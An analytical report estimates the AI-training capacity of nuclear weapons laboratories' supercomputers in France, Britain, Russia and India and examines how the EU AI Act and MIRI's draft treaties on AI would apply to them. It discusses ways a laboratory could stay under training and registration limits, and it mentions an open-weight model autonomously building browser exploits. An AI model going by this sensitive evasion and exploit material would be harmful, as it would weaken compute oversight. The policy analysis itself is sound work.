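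The article gives no source for its claim about ANUPAM, and much of the rest relies on unnamed officials. One of them, a DRDO scientist, explained how India would make gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of nuclear fuel into another. This method works with highly enriched uranium but not with plutonium, because stray neutrons would start the chain reaction too early. Yet the article's estimates of India's bomb material are all for plutonium. Either the scientist knew little about the weapons or the reporter misunderstood him, and both possibilities are reasons to doubt the rest of the article.

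The central claim is probably still true. On 13 May 1998 the Indian government announced that it had carried out that day's tests partly to collect data for better computer simulation of weapon designs. BARC designs the weapons, and ANUPAM was its fastest known computer. The announcement didn't mention ANUPAM, but it is much better evidence than the magazine's.

ANUPAM was also powerful enough to be useful. At 1.5 gigaflop/s, the 1998 machine was faster than any computer that American weapons designers had in the early 1970s. The larger 64-node machine from 1995 had at most 16 gigabytes of memory. A simple implosion code needs 40 bytes per cell to store density, energy and three components of velocity. A two-dimensional mesh of a million cells would need only 40 megabytes, but a three-dimensional mesh of a billion cells would need 40 gigabytes. BARC could therefore have run detailed two-dimensional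 simulations, but only fairly coarse three-dimensional ones.

The careers of two former BARC directors suggest a link between the centre's supercomputing and weapons programs. In its profiles of past directors, BARC (2025) credits Rajagopala Chidambaram with advancing supercomputing at the centre and Anil Kakodkar with a key role in the 1998 nuclear tests. Chidambaram was director from 1990 to 1993, when the ANUPAM project began, and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission during the tests. He specialized in high-pressure physics, which covers how metals behave when explosives compress them. This evidence is only circumstantial, since both men also ran large civil programs.

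Less evidence is available for the later machines. Apte and colleagues, who built the machines, list reactor physics, chemistry, fluid dynamics and the simulation of molecules and structures as uses of the early ANUPAMs, but not weapons. Several of these methods are also useful in weapons work, as they are in France. India has very little test data, and some Indian scientists, including a senior DRDO official who helped run the 1998 tests, have since disputed whether its hydrogen bomb worked properly. BARC's designers therefore have a stronger motive than most to use whatever computing they can get.

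### The defence laboratories

ANURAG's computers, called PACE, were mainly for aerodynamics, the study of how air flows around aircraft and missiles. According to Outlook India, DRDO used a version called PACEPLUS to simulate the effects of missiles and warheads, and would combine the results with BARC's to design nuclear weapons. No other public source connects a DRDO computer to the nuclear program so directly, and the Outlook India report has the weaknesses already described. ANURAG had closed as a separate laboratory by 2020, and its staff moved to other DRDO laboratories in Hyderabad, Bangalore and Delhi.

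DRDO very probably does some nuclear weapons computing. A warhead's implosion depends on chemical explosives, in which DRDO has the expertise. Outlook India names two DRDO laboratories in Pune, one for energetic materials and one for armaments, as partners in the weapons work. The designers of the explosive parts would want to simulate them, and could do so on their laboratory's own computer without BARC.

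BARC has also supplied computing and equipment to conventional defence projects. In June 2000 it installed a 5-gigaflop ANUPAM to run an airflow code at the Aeronautical Development Agency in Bangalore, which was designing India's Tejas fighter. It sold other ANUPAMs to universities and the space program, so the name doesn't show whether a machine is for nuclear, conventional military or civil work. BARC has developed a platform for the Tejas's radar antenna and works on control systems for missile seekers, the devices that guide a missile to its target.

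DRDO also has a laboratory for AI and robotics in Bangalore. DRDO's laboratories probably bought AI servers between 2024 and 2026, as most large research organisations did, but DRDO doesn't appear to have announced a large AI computer in that period. None of its AI systems has a known link to nuclear weapons. DRDO might train large models for unclassified work on rented commercial GPUs or a civil government AI computer. One such computer, AIRAWAT, which C-DAC runs, began with 200 petaflop/s in mixed precision, twenty times as much as the Institute for Plasma Research's GPU system.

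### One centre, two kinds of work

India is the hardest of the four countries to classify because BARC does not publicly separate its civil work from its weapons work. France's CEA also does both, but its military applications directorate has its own staff, budget and computing centre. Britain's AWE and the two Russian institutes are primarily weapons laboratories. BARC's director can review the centre's year, including its work on reactors, cancer treatment and a new variety of banana, without mentioning weapons.

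BARC's computers are also hard to divide between weapons and civilian work. BARC decided early on to build general-purpose machines for all its scientists instead of a special cluster for each subject. By 2008 several of these machines were in one building and shared a storage system, so users could move easily between them. Users could also log in from elsewhere at BARC over its internal network. Warhead designers would probably not want to keep their files on such a system, and BARC may well have a separate computer for them, in which case Atulya's speed is a poor guide to the weapons program's capacity. Even if the designers do use Atulya, its speed overstates that capacity, because reactor engineers and chemists use much of the machine's time.

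None of the obvious ways to draft a military exemption would work well for BARC. An exemption for computers belonging to defence ministries would not cover BARC, which belongs to the Department of Atomic Energy. One for weapons laboratories would cover every computer at the centre, including any used only for medicine or reactor design. An exemption for weapons calculations would fit best in principle, but a shared machine might run both reactor and warhead codes, and foreign governments would have to rely on India to tell them which calculations were for weapons.

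India could solve much of this problem by moving its weapons codes to a dedicated machine and declaring its other computers. It would then have to reveal that the dedicated machine exists, and perhaps its size, which it has so far avoided doing. BARC could more easily produce records for the declared computers. Apte and colleagues describe BARC-written software that schedules jobs, tracks how much of the system they use and monitors about 3,000 components of the Ajeya machine.

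### Who reviews BARC

BARC left the remit of India's civil nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, in 2000. The BARC Safety Council, an internal body, now regulates its facilities, whereas in Britain an outside regulator does the equivalent safety work. BARC celebrated the council's 25 years of work in October 2025 (BARC, 2025), which fits the 2000 date. The council granted 97 clearances in the year before the address in BARC's *Founder's Day* (2024), and 72 in the following year. These clearances cover stages in building and running BARC's facilities, and nothing public suggests that the council examines the computers' calculations.

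The Department of Atomic Energy answers directly to the prime minister. Its secretary in 2025 was Mohanty, who had run BARC until 2023 and presumably knew what ANUPAM was used for. The department is therefore well informed about BARC but hardly independent of it. Parliament votes on the department's budget, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's state auditor, can examine its spending. Neither appears to have published anything about how BARC divides its computing between civil and military work.

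International inspectors can't provide the missing information, because India kept BARC's Trombay site on the military side when it separated its civil and military nuclear facilities under a 2006 plan.

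## How much AI training the four programs could do

Of the four weapons programs, only France's has acknowledged a computer that could train a large AI model within weeks. The others may own one too, but the machines they have announced are too small.

| Program | Latest known machine | Date of the evidence | FP64 speed (petaflop/s) | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
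| France | EXA1-HE | 2025–2026 | 180 peak | 2,688 Grace Hopper superchips | about 2,700 | High |
| Britain | Vulcan | 2019 | "more than 7" | none announced | 14 to 19 | Good for Vulcan, low for what AWE runs now |
| Russia | Sarov's petaflop machine | 2011 | 1 peak | none announced | about 2 | Low, and the machine has probably gone |
| India | ANUPAM-Atulya | undated, after 2016 | 1.35 Linpack | not announced | about 4 without GPUs, about 40 with them | Low |

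The figures for Vulcan and the Sarov machine are based on their speed with 32-bit numbers, the shortest format their processors could use for training. Atulya's range depends on which chips it uses. If it has only CPUs and is about as efficient as France's EXA1-HF, its peak is about 1.85 petaflop/s and it equals about 4 H100s. If GPUs provide the same share of its speed as they do in EXA1-HE, it equals about 40 H100s.

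The table includes only one machine per country. Adding EXA1-HF would raise the French total by less than 3 per cent. In Britain and Russia, a single unannounced GPU machine could make the figures above far too low.

### Training times on EXA1-HE

EXA1-HE's 2,688 superchips can each perform 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, for a combined peak of 2.66 × 10^18. Training runs fall short of peak because chips spend much of the time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of peak, the machine would sustain about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, so a run of 10^24 operations would take about 940,000 seconds, or 11 days.

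| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | FP16 at 40% of peak | FP8 at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Proposed threshold for monitoring | 2.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 10^24 | Proposed ban | 11 days | 4 days |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 44 days | 17 days |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 109 days | 44 days |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | Claude 3 Opus | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^26 | Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 3 years | 14 months |
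| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 15 years | 6 years |

The two proposed limits and the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The figure for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a rough estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

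The last column assumes 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), which the H100 performs at twice its FP16 speed. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50 per cent of peak when they estimate what training runs cost. On those assumptions, EXA1-HE would work 2.5 times as fast. Some training steps still need higher precision, and a physics laboratory would have little experience with FP8, so four days for 10^24 operations is close to the best it could do and 11 days is a safer guess.

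*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation. Using FP8 would therefore not help a laboratory stay under the draft treaty's limits.

EXA1-HE could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in a year of running continuously at the FP16 rate. That is 34 times the threshold in the proposed ban and about twice the estimated training compute of Claude 3 Opus.

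### Machines without accelerators

The tentative draft would make governments declare any "covered chip cluster", meaning a linked set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. It defines an H100-equivalent by either FP16 speed or TPP. The two measures give the same result for an H100, but an older CPU counts for twice as much by TPP as by the speed it could reach in training.

| Machine | FP64 peak assumed (petaflop/s) | H100-equivalents by 32-bit speed | H100-equivalents by TPP |
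|---|---|---|---|
| EXA1-HF | 36 | 73 | 145 |
| Vulcan | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Atulya, if it has only CPUs | 1.85 | 4 | 7 |
| Sarov, 2011 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ANUPAM-Adhya, 2010–11 | 0.047 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Vulcan is below the 16-chip line by 32-bit speed but above it by TPP. The draft would probably cover Vulcan, because it calculates a cluster's capacity by adding up the TPP of each chip. But it also refers to "effective" capacity, and British officials could argue that only the 32-bit speed is effective. That argument would not exempt Vulcan if Cray's 7 petaflop/s was a Linpack figure, because Vulcan would then equal about 19 H100s by 32-bit speed and 39 by TPP.

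The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", but the Sarov machine is below the threshold by either measure, and so is Atulya if it has only CPUs.

None of these machines could train a large model in a useful time. Vulcan would need three weeks for a training run of 10^22 operations and nearly six years for one of 10^24. The Sarov machine would need five months for the smaller run and forty years for the larger. Declaring Vulcan would be useful mainly because inspectors would learn which building AWE is likely to use for a much faster replacement.

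That replacement could be useful for AI even if it had no accelerators. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 list, has none, and its core count implies about 45,000 CPUs. Its builders could not buy American GPUs because of export controls and developed their own 304-core processors, according to 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. LineShine's measured score on the lower-precision test is about three times EXA1-HE's theoretical peak in FP16. The conversions above therefore work for CPUs from before the early 2020s but could badly underrate a newer machine whose CPUs contain matrix units.

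### What an unannounced machine could do

One H100 running for a year at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations. A laboratory would need about 80 H100s, or ten ordinary eight-chip servers, to reach 10^24 operations within a year. The physics institute at Dubna installed two such servers in 2025, despite the export ban. Ten would be a modest order for Sarov or Snezhinsk, and foreign governments could easily miss it. Reaching 10^26 operations in a year would take about 8,000 chips, which would be much harder to smuggle.

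Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much AI training Britain's program could do. France's EXA1-HE draws 1,770 kilowatts, according to TOP500, or about 0.66 kilowatts per superchip. At that rate, the recent 1.4-megawatt rise in AWE's electricity use would be enough to power about 2,100 superchips, which could perform 10^24 operations in two weeks.

France's next machine could make all of the French training times much shorter. If it had an FP64 peak of 1 exaflop/s, it would need about 15,000 chips of the H100's generation and could perform 10^26 operations in a little over six months.

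Newer chips could give it still more AI capacity for the same speed in physics. NVIDIA's B200 has an FP64 peak of only about 40 teraflop/s but equals about 2.5 H100s for AI (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). An exaflop of FP64 would take 25,000 B200s, which would equal more than 60,000 H100s for AI. A physics laboratory might well prefer a chip with stronger FP64, such as the AMD GPUs in Alice Recoque. But NNSA (2026) announced in July that the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had chosen NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, for its next two supercomputers. Weapons programs may end up with large AI computers simply because they buy the simulation machines that vendors now sell.

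The prospect of a faster machine also makes a three-year run on EXA1-HE unattractive. Epoch AI estimates how long a training run is worth continuing by comparing it with a run that starts later and has better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget. If the French directorate expected an exaflop machine within two years, it could wait, do the 10^26 run on that machine and still finish before EXA1-HE would.

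### The largest AI clusters and training runs

The leading AI companies own far larger machines. The biggest site in Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about 550 times as many as EXA1-HE. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas has 1.019 million. At 40 per cent of peak, Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 operations in half an hour and 10^26 in two days. A single training run may not be able to use the whole site, because Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not they are networked.

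China's large sites are smaller but still far more powerful than EXA1-HE. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images and chip sales that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the low end is 13 times EXA1-HE's capacity. They put Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger, which implies 1.1 million H100-equivalents rather than 1.475 million, but the difference hardly affects the comparison with France.

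The gap has widened quickly. In September 2024 the record holder, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, 37 times as many as EXA1-HE has now. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while weapons laboratories replace their computers about every five years. EXA1-HE now accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the world's AI computing, which 翁, citing Epoch, puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

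Comparing training runs gives a smaller gap than comparing data centres, because AI companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments. The largest run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers publish few such figures, so larger runs may have happened since. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take EXA1-HE more than 70 years.

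But many strong models use much less. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training, and that many used considerably less. backslashN, who drew attention to the disclosure on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 5 December 2026), considers it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

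EXA1-HE partly supports that concern. It could do the computation to train a typical 2026 Claude model in 14 months to three years, or one that used 3 × 10^25 operations in a few months. But the directorate would also need Anthropic's methods, without which the same number of operations would produce a much weaker model. And since France publishes EXA1-HE's size, a monitoring system could hardly overlook it. The concern applies better to an unannounced machine of the same size.

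### What a laboratory would need besides chips

**Data.** Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 operations would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, or about 25 terabytes of text. Staff could carry that into a secure building on one or two hard drives. EXA1-HE's storage system delivers 240 gigabytes per second, according to Wiber, so it could read all the text in under two minutes.

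A weapons laboratory could not supply that much text itself. An archive of a million reports, each 10,000 words long, would come to about 13 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of what is needed. The laboratory would have to rely on public collections of web text. These are large enough, but AI developers do a lot of work to filter them and add better material, and keep much of that work secret.

Memory would not be a problem in France. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes plus working space. EXA1-HE has about 258 terabytes of fast memory if it uses the common version of the superchip, which has 96 gigabytes per chip.

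The network is a more serious limit. On Linpack, EXA1-HE achieves about 34 teraflop/s per superchip, while Venado at Los Alamos and Alps in Switzerland, built from the same chips, achieve about 42. The most likely cause is EXA1-HE's network, which gives each superchip one BXI link at 100 gigabits per second, half the speed of the links in the other two machines. A cap on power is a less likely explanation, because EXA1-HE also does less arithmetic per watt than the other two. If training slowed by the same proportion as Linpack, EXA1-HE would reach about 32 per cent of its peak instead of 40, and 10^24 operations would take two weeks.

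The effect could be much worse if programmers arranged the work badly. After every training step, the chips have to combine their proposed adjustments to the model. If every node of four superchips kept its own copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip would have to send about 70 gigabytes per step. That would take nearly six seconds, while the arithmetic for a batch of four million tokens would take less than two. Splitting each copy across eight nodes would cut the exchange to under a second. AI companies do this routinely, and the directorate's programmers, who have long divided simulations among thousands of processors, could probably learn to do it.

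**Staff.** Experience with large models would be harder to acquire. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies use a lot of computing on experiments to find out which training methods work before starting a long run. It reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. If a laboratory needed as much computing for experiments as for the final run, all the times above would double.

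The CEA has people who study large language models, but they don't necessarily work on weapons. CEA (2025), the program of a computing workshop that October, lists a talk by a speaker from the agency's technology research division on the computing needs of language and vision models. The two talks listed for the military applications directorate were about moving physics codes to GPUs. In Britain, AWE's joint work with the Hartree Centre would help AWE scientists use AI in their research, but it falls short of training a large language model.

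A determined organisation can hire people with this expertise or buy it from outside. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25. EXA1-HE could perform that many operations in four months.

**Time free from simulation.** The CEA reserves EXA1 for defence programs, and building a new guarantee standard takes about two years on a machine of this class. If the directorate gave a tenth of EXA1-HE to AI training, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take more than three months and one of 10^25 FLOP about three years.

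The directorate also uses the machine for work other than warhead simulation. In one of its workshop talks, the speaker compared CPU and GPU versions of Arlene, a code the directorate uses in its work on stealth, in a test that used all of both EXA1 partitions. The directorate can therefore clear the whole machine for a single job, though a test like this presumably takes hours or days. A training run that needed the whole machine for months would obviously delay weapons work, and the directorate would have to consider the AI model more urgent than that work.

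For now, the directorate seems interested in AI mainly for physics. Digitalisation World reported that when EXA1-HE was launched, Jacques-Charles Lafoucriere, a program director at the directorate, said the machine would meet the Simulation program's "HPC and AI needs" (HPC is high-performance computing). His statement is better evidence than NVIDIA's marketing that the directorate intends to use AI, but it suggests small models that assist simulation.

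### Fine-tuning and running existing models

A laboratory can avoid most of these difficulties by starting with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Fine-tuning, or training such a model a little further on new material, takes very little computing. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on one pass through the archive of a million reports would take about 5.5 × 10^21 operations. EXA1-HE could do this in an hour and a half. Vulcan would need about 11 days and the 2011 Sarov machine 11 weeks, if their software also reached 40 per cent of peak, which is optimistic for CPUs.

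All three weapons programs with a machine in that comparison could therefore adapt an existing model to their own classified documents without reaching the 10^22 operations at which the draft agreements start to require reports. India's could too if Atulya is available for this. A larger fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations, the most the tentative draft allows after a model's initial training, would take EXA1-HE 26 hours.

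Running an already trained model depends mostly on memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte. Sixteen of EXA1-HE's superchips could hold it with room for the calculations, so the whole machine could run 168 copies at once, each serving many users. Vulcan might be able to run the same model from ordinary memory, but much more slowly.

A defence laboratory could already use an open-weight model for cyberattacks, or for writing simulation code, without doing any training itself. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 autonomously built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked out the vulnerabilities from software patches that had not yet reached users.

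It would not need a supercomputer either. Two eight-chip H100 servers, like those at Dubna, together have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the trillion-parameter model. The tentative draft would not cover the two servers on their own, because it applies only to clusters above 16 H100s.

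## What AI laws and draft agreements say about defence computers

Existing AI law barely applies to weapons computers. MIRI's two draft agreements would cover most of them, but none of the four states is likely to accept the terms as written.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. France is the only one of the four states it binds, because the other three are not EU members. A British, Russian or Indian laboratory would come under it mainly by supplying an AI system or model to users in the EU.

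Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry, a public agency or a company. The exclusion therefore covers France's military applications directorate. It also covers the private companies that use CCMD, the defence computing centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, as long as they work only on defence.

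The Act's preamble, in the text from the Council of the EU, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states and that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in warfare. International law restricts how armed forces may use an AI weapon, but no treaty in force limits the size of the models a military laboratory may train.

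The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, a system supplied for both military and civil purposes falls under the Act, although military users can still use it for military work. This could matter at Bruyères-le-Châtel, where the computers of France's military applications directorate also serve tsunami-warning studies. If the directorate's staff built one AI system to detect foreign nuclear tests and to warn of tsunamis, the Act would probably apply to its use for tsunami warning.

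Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, has published an argument that the exclusion may be narrower than it looks, because other laws still apply and national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. This is a problem for police and border agencies, but much less so for a warhead laboratory, whose work is clearly military.

The Act also regulates AI systems and models but has no rules for the computers that train them, so France does not have to register EXA1-HE with the European Union. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but left the military exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged.

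### A model that leaves the weapons laboratory

The directorate would need a little over four months to train a general-purpose language model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations on EXA1-HE. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose systemic risks. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

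The directorate would have to do none of this while it kept the model for defence work, because the duties for general-purpose models begin only when a developer puts one on the EU market. A strict reader could argue that the defence exclusion in Article 2(3) doesn't cover a model on its own, since it refers to AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. But Article 2(3) also protects France's powers over national security, and a separate exclusion expressly covers models that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research.

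Suppose that two years later the CEA offered the model to French companies for engineering work. Under the preamble, a military system falls under the Act as soon as someone uses it for a civil purpose, even temporarily. The operations already used in training would still count, because the 10^25 presumption depends on the total, whatever its purpose. The CEA would have to notify the Commission, although it could argue that the model was harmless despite its size. It is unclear when the two-week notification period would start for a model that was exempt when it crossed the threshold, but the most sensible date is probably when the CEA decided to release it.

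The CEA would also have to give the Commission documents about how it trained the model. If the training data included classified reports, France could withhold details under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets a member state refuse to disclose information if doing so would harm its essential security interests. The July 2026 amendment put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of many systems whose developer also built the underlying model. But a national regulator must assist when an investigation involves a public authority's data, so French officials would probably take part in any investigation of the CEA.

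A more cautious laboratory could keep the large model secret and release only a smaller one trained on its answers. The Act counts the computing used to generate those answers. Whether it also counts the computing used to train the large model is less clear, so the smaller model might stay below 10^25 operations.

The Commission would therefore learn of a large military model only when its owner released it. This limit is reasonable for a law about products on the European market, but it makes the Act nearly useless to another government that wants to know what France is training.

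### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted a Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI leaves out weapons work in two ways. Article 3(2) lets governments exclude activities that protect national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes this as a "blanket exemption", but governments must still carry out those activities in line with human rights law, according to an EU proposal on the convention reproduced by EU Monitor. National defence is outside the convention altogether,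 because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work. The convention's human rights condition would therefore apply to a spy agency's AI but not to a warhead laboratory's.

According to Opinio Juris, the explanatory report extends the security exemption to every type of entity, which would include private contractors. By its own terms, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, so contractors have a weaker guarantee than under the AI Act, where the same rule is in the article itself. Companies that work on warheads can rely on the defence exclusion instead.

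Britain and the EU signed the convention in September 2024, but a treaty's terms do not bind a state until it ratifies. France would be bound through the EU, whose agreements also bind its member states. The convention does not bind Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in March 2022, or India, which has never been a member.

The United Nations has also treated military AI separately. In March 2024 the General Assembly limited its first resolution on AI to systems outside the military domain. That December it adopted a resolution on military AI, which affirmed that existing international law applies and asked governments for their views. Neither resolution is binding or limits what a military laboratory may train.

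### Training limits, and what inspectors could read

MIRI wrote its draft agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, which it expects would lead to human extinction. The tentative draft came out with the book If Anyone Builds It in September 2025, and Scher and colleagues published a revised version that November. Neither draft exempts military computers, and no government has adopted either.

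Article IV of the November draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10^23. Runs above 10^22 but within these limits need advance approval, and smaller runs do not.

The draft would not affect most of a weapons laboratory's computing, because it defines a training run as a process that adjusts an AI's parameters. The fusion simulation that Sarov wants to run would take forty times as many operations as the approval threshold, but it does not train an AI. An inspector who knew only how many operations the machine had performed could not tell the simulation from a large training run.

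The neural networks that speed up physics codes count as AI, but they are usually small enough to train with fewer than 10^22 operations. A few might exceed that threshold because the draft converts operations to their FP16 equivalent where that gives a higher total. An FP64 operation would presumably count as four, so a network trained entirely in FP64 would need approval after 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which EXA1-HE could perform in under ten hours.

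Language models would be more likely to need approval. A laboratory could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model once on an archive of a million classified reports without telling anyone. A second pass would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^22 operations, which would require approval.

The laboratory would then have to give the technical body that runs the agreement all its training code and supervised access to all its data. The body could refuse the training run if the laboratory withheld too much. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the run in writing, at the site, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. They could not take away data or storage devices. But the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and a model trained on warhead reports can reproduce parts of them. Article XIII keeps other governments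 from getting the model itself unless its owner agrees, but Article X requires the body to pass all other information it receives to the American and Chinese governments.

Scher and colleagues say supervision and access logs should protect classified data, among other things. Britain, France and India would not let a Chinese inspector look through a warhead archive under any supervision, and Russia would not let an American do so, though these safeguards might satisfy a company with trade secrets. The four countries' laboratories would probably keep their runs below 10^22 or abandon the project. They might also split the work into several smaller runs, since the draft does not appear to specify whether repeated runs on the same model count as one.

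The technical body can also authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as training AI for self-driving cars or medicine. France could request an exception for physics models, but the United States or China could veto it.

### Registering the machines

Under Article V, governments must declare every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. The register must include each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how the chips are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Governments must update it every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval.

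The November draft still lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that they rely on a cluster's total capacity because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The rule applies to any cluster above the threshold that its owner could configure for AI. A laboratory could not avoid it by dividing a machine into groups of 16 chips, because the draft counts chips in the same place together and forbids splitting a cluster for that purpose.

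The register would reveal different things about each state:

- **France** has already published most of what it would have to declare. The serial numbers would be new.
- **Britain** would have to disclose whether Vulcan has a successor, and which chips it uses.
- **Russia** would have the most to lose from serial numbers. If Sarov or Snezhinsk has recent American chips, they almost certainly came through resellers. The manufacturer could match each number to its first buyer, and American investigators could follow the trail from there.
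- **India** would have to reveal any separate weapons machine at BARC.

Some of the practical rules fit weapons sites badly. Laboratories often destroy hardware that has held secret data, but Article V would bar them from destroying an AI chip without outside oversight. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Under the draft, governments should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, which is how France keeps the two parts of EXA1. Scher and colleagues accept that this separation may not be worth the inconvenience.

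The plan for carrying out the agreement goes further and would move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into a smaller number of secure, monitored facilities. Data centres above 10,000 could stay where they are. Vulcan and any small GPU cluster at BARC would therefore have to move unless their sites became monitored facilities. No weapons laboratory would send its computer to a shared building, so turning the existing sites into monitored facilities is the only realistic option. The plan leaves open what would happen to machines between 1,000 and 10,000, such as EXA1-HE.

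The plan's timetable also differs from the treaty text. Officials would find and register clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days, but they would have two years for the smallest. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below about 100 H100-equivalents to be quite difficult to find. A state that hid a small machine at a weapons site could probably keep it hidden past the treaty's 120-day deadline.

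### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

Article VII requires continuous checks on how covered clusters use their chips. The options include resident inspectors, cameras, measuring electricity use and rerunning declared jobs. If the technical body can't get enough assurance, the owner must switch the cluster off.

The body may also restrict how the chips operate, and some restrictions would disrupt a weapons computer's work much more than others. Slower connections between chips would hinder AI training but also cripple physics simulations. A limit on low-precision arithmetic would harm the simulations far less. If EXA1-HE could run only in FP64, its simulations could continue mostly as before, while its peak speed for AI training would fall about fifteenfold.

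Article VII(5) is the closest the draft comes to a military exemption. It lets the technical body vary its checks according to how likely clusters are to do AI work and "their sensitivity as relevant to national security". A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who do enter.

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason and a political reason for treating sites differently. Different machines need different monitoring methods, and intelligence agencies or militaries "may not want any monitoring of their data centers". Some of these sites exceed the threshold without doing any AI work. The technical body would still have to verify that none of them was training dangerous models. Scher and colleagues also admit that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement "if it is viewed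 as unfair".

Both criteria in Article VII(5) would support light checks on a machine like Vulcan, which is secret and nearly useless for AI. The criteria conflict for EXA1-HE, which is equally secret but could exceed the 10^24 limit in less than two weeks. The draft does not specify which criterion should prevail.

The clause also applies only to checks on chip use, so it would not relax the register in Article V or the rules on training code and data in Article IV. Even if a weapons laboratory persuaded the technical body to keep inspectors out of its computer hall, it could still have to admit American and Chinese inspectors before a training run of 10^22 operations.

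Unlike the tentative draft, the November version includes remote deactivation among the possible methods, which would let the council governing the agreement disable chips if it could not verify compliance. This change would particularly worry France, which has its weapons computers built at home to secure its access to them. It is very hard to imagine France accepting an off switch controlled by the United States and China.

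### Force, withdrawal and whistleblowers

Other articles would make joining risky for any nuclear-armed state. Article XII allows members to act against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. They should try sanctions and similar measures first, but as a last resort they may sabotage or bomb AI hardware. Other members agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A target at Sarov or Aldermaston would be inside a complex that designs nuclear weapons, and Aldermaston also makes them. A government would be reckless to promise not to retaliate for an attack there.

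A state that wants to withdraw must also give a year's notice and, during that year, remove all its covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. France could not leave without giving up the computers that let it guarantee its warheads without nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They want to stop states from joining, building up their computing and then leaving to race ahead.

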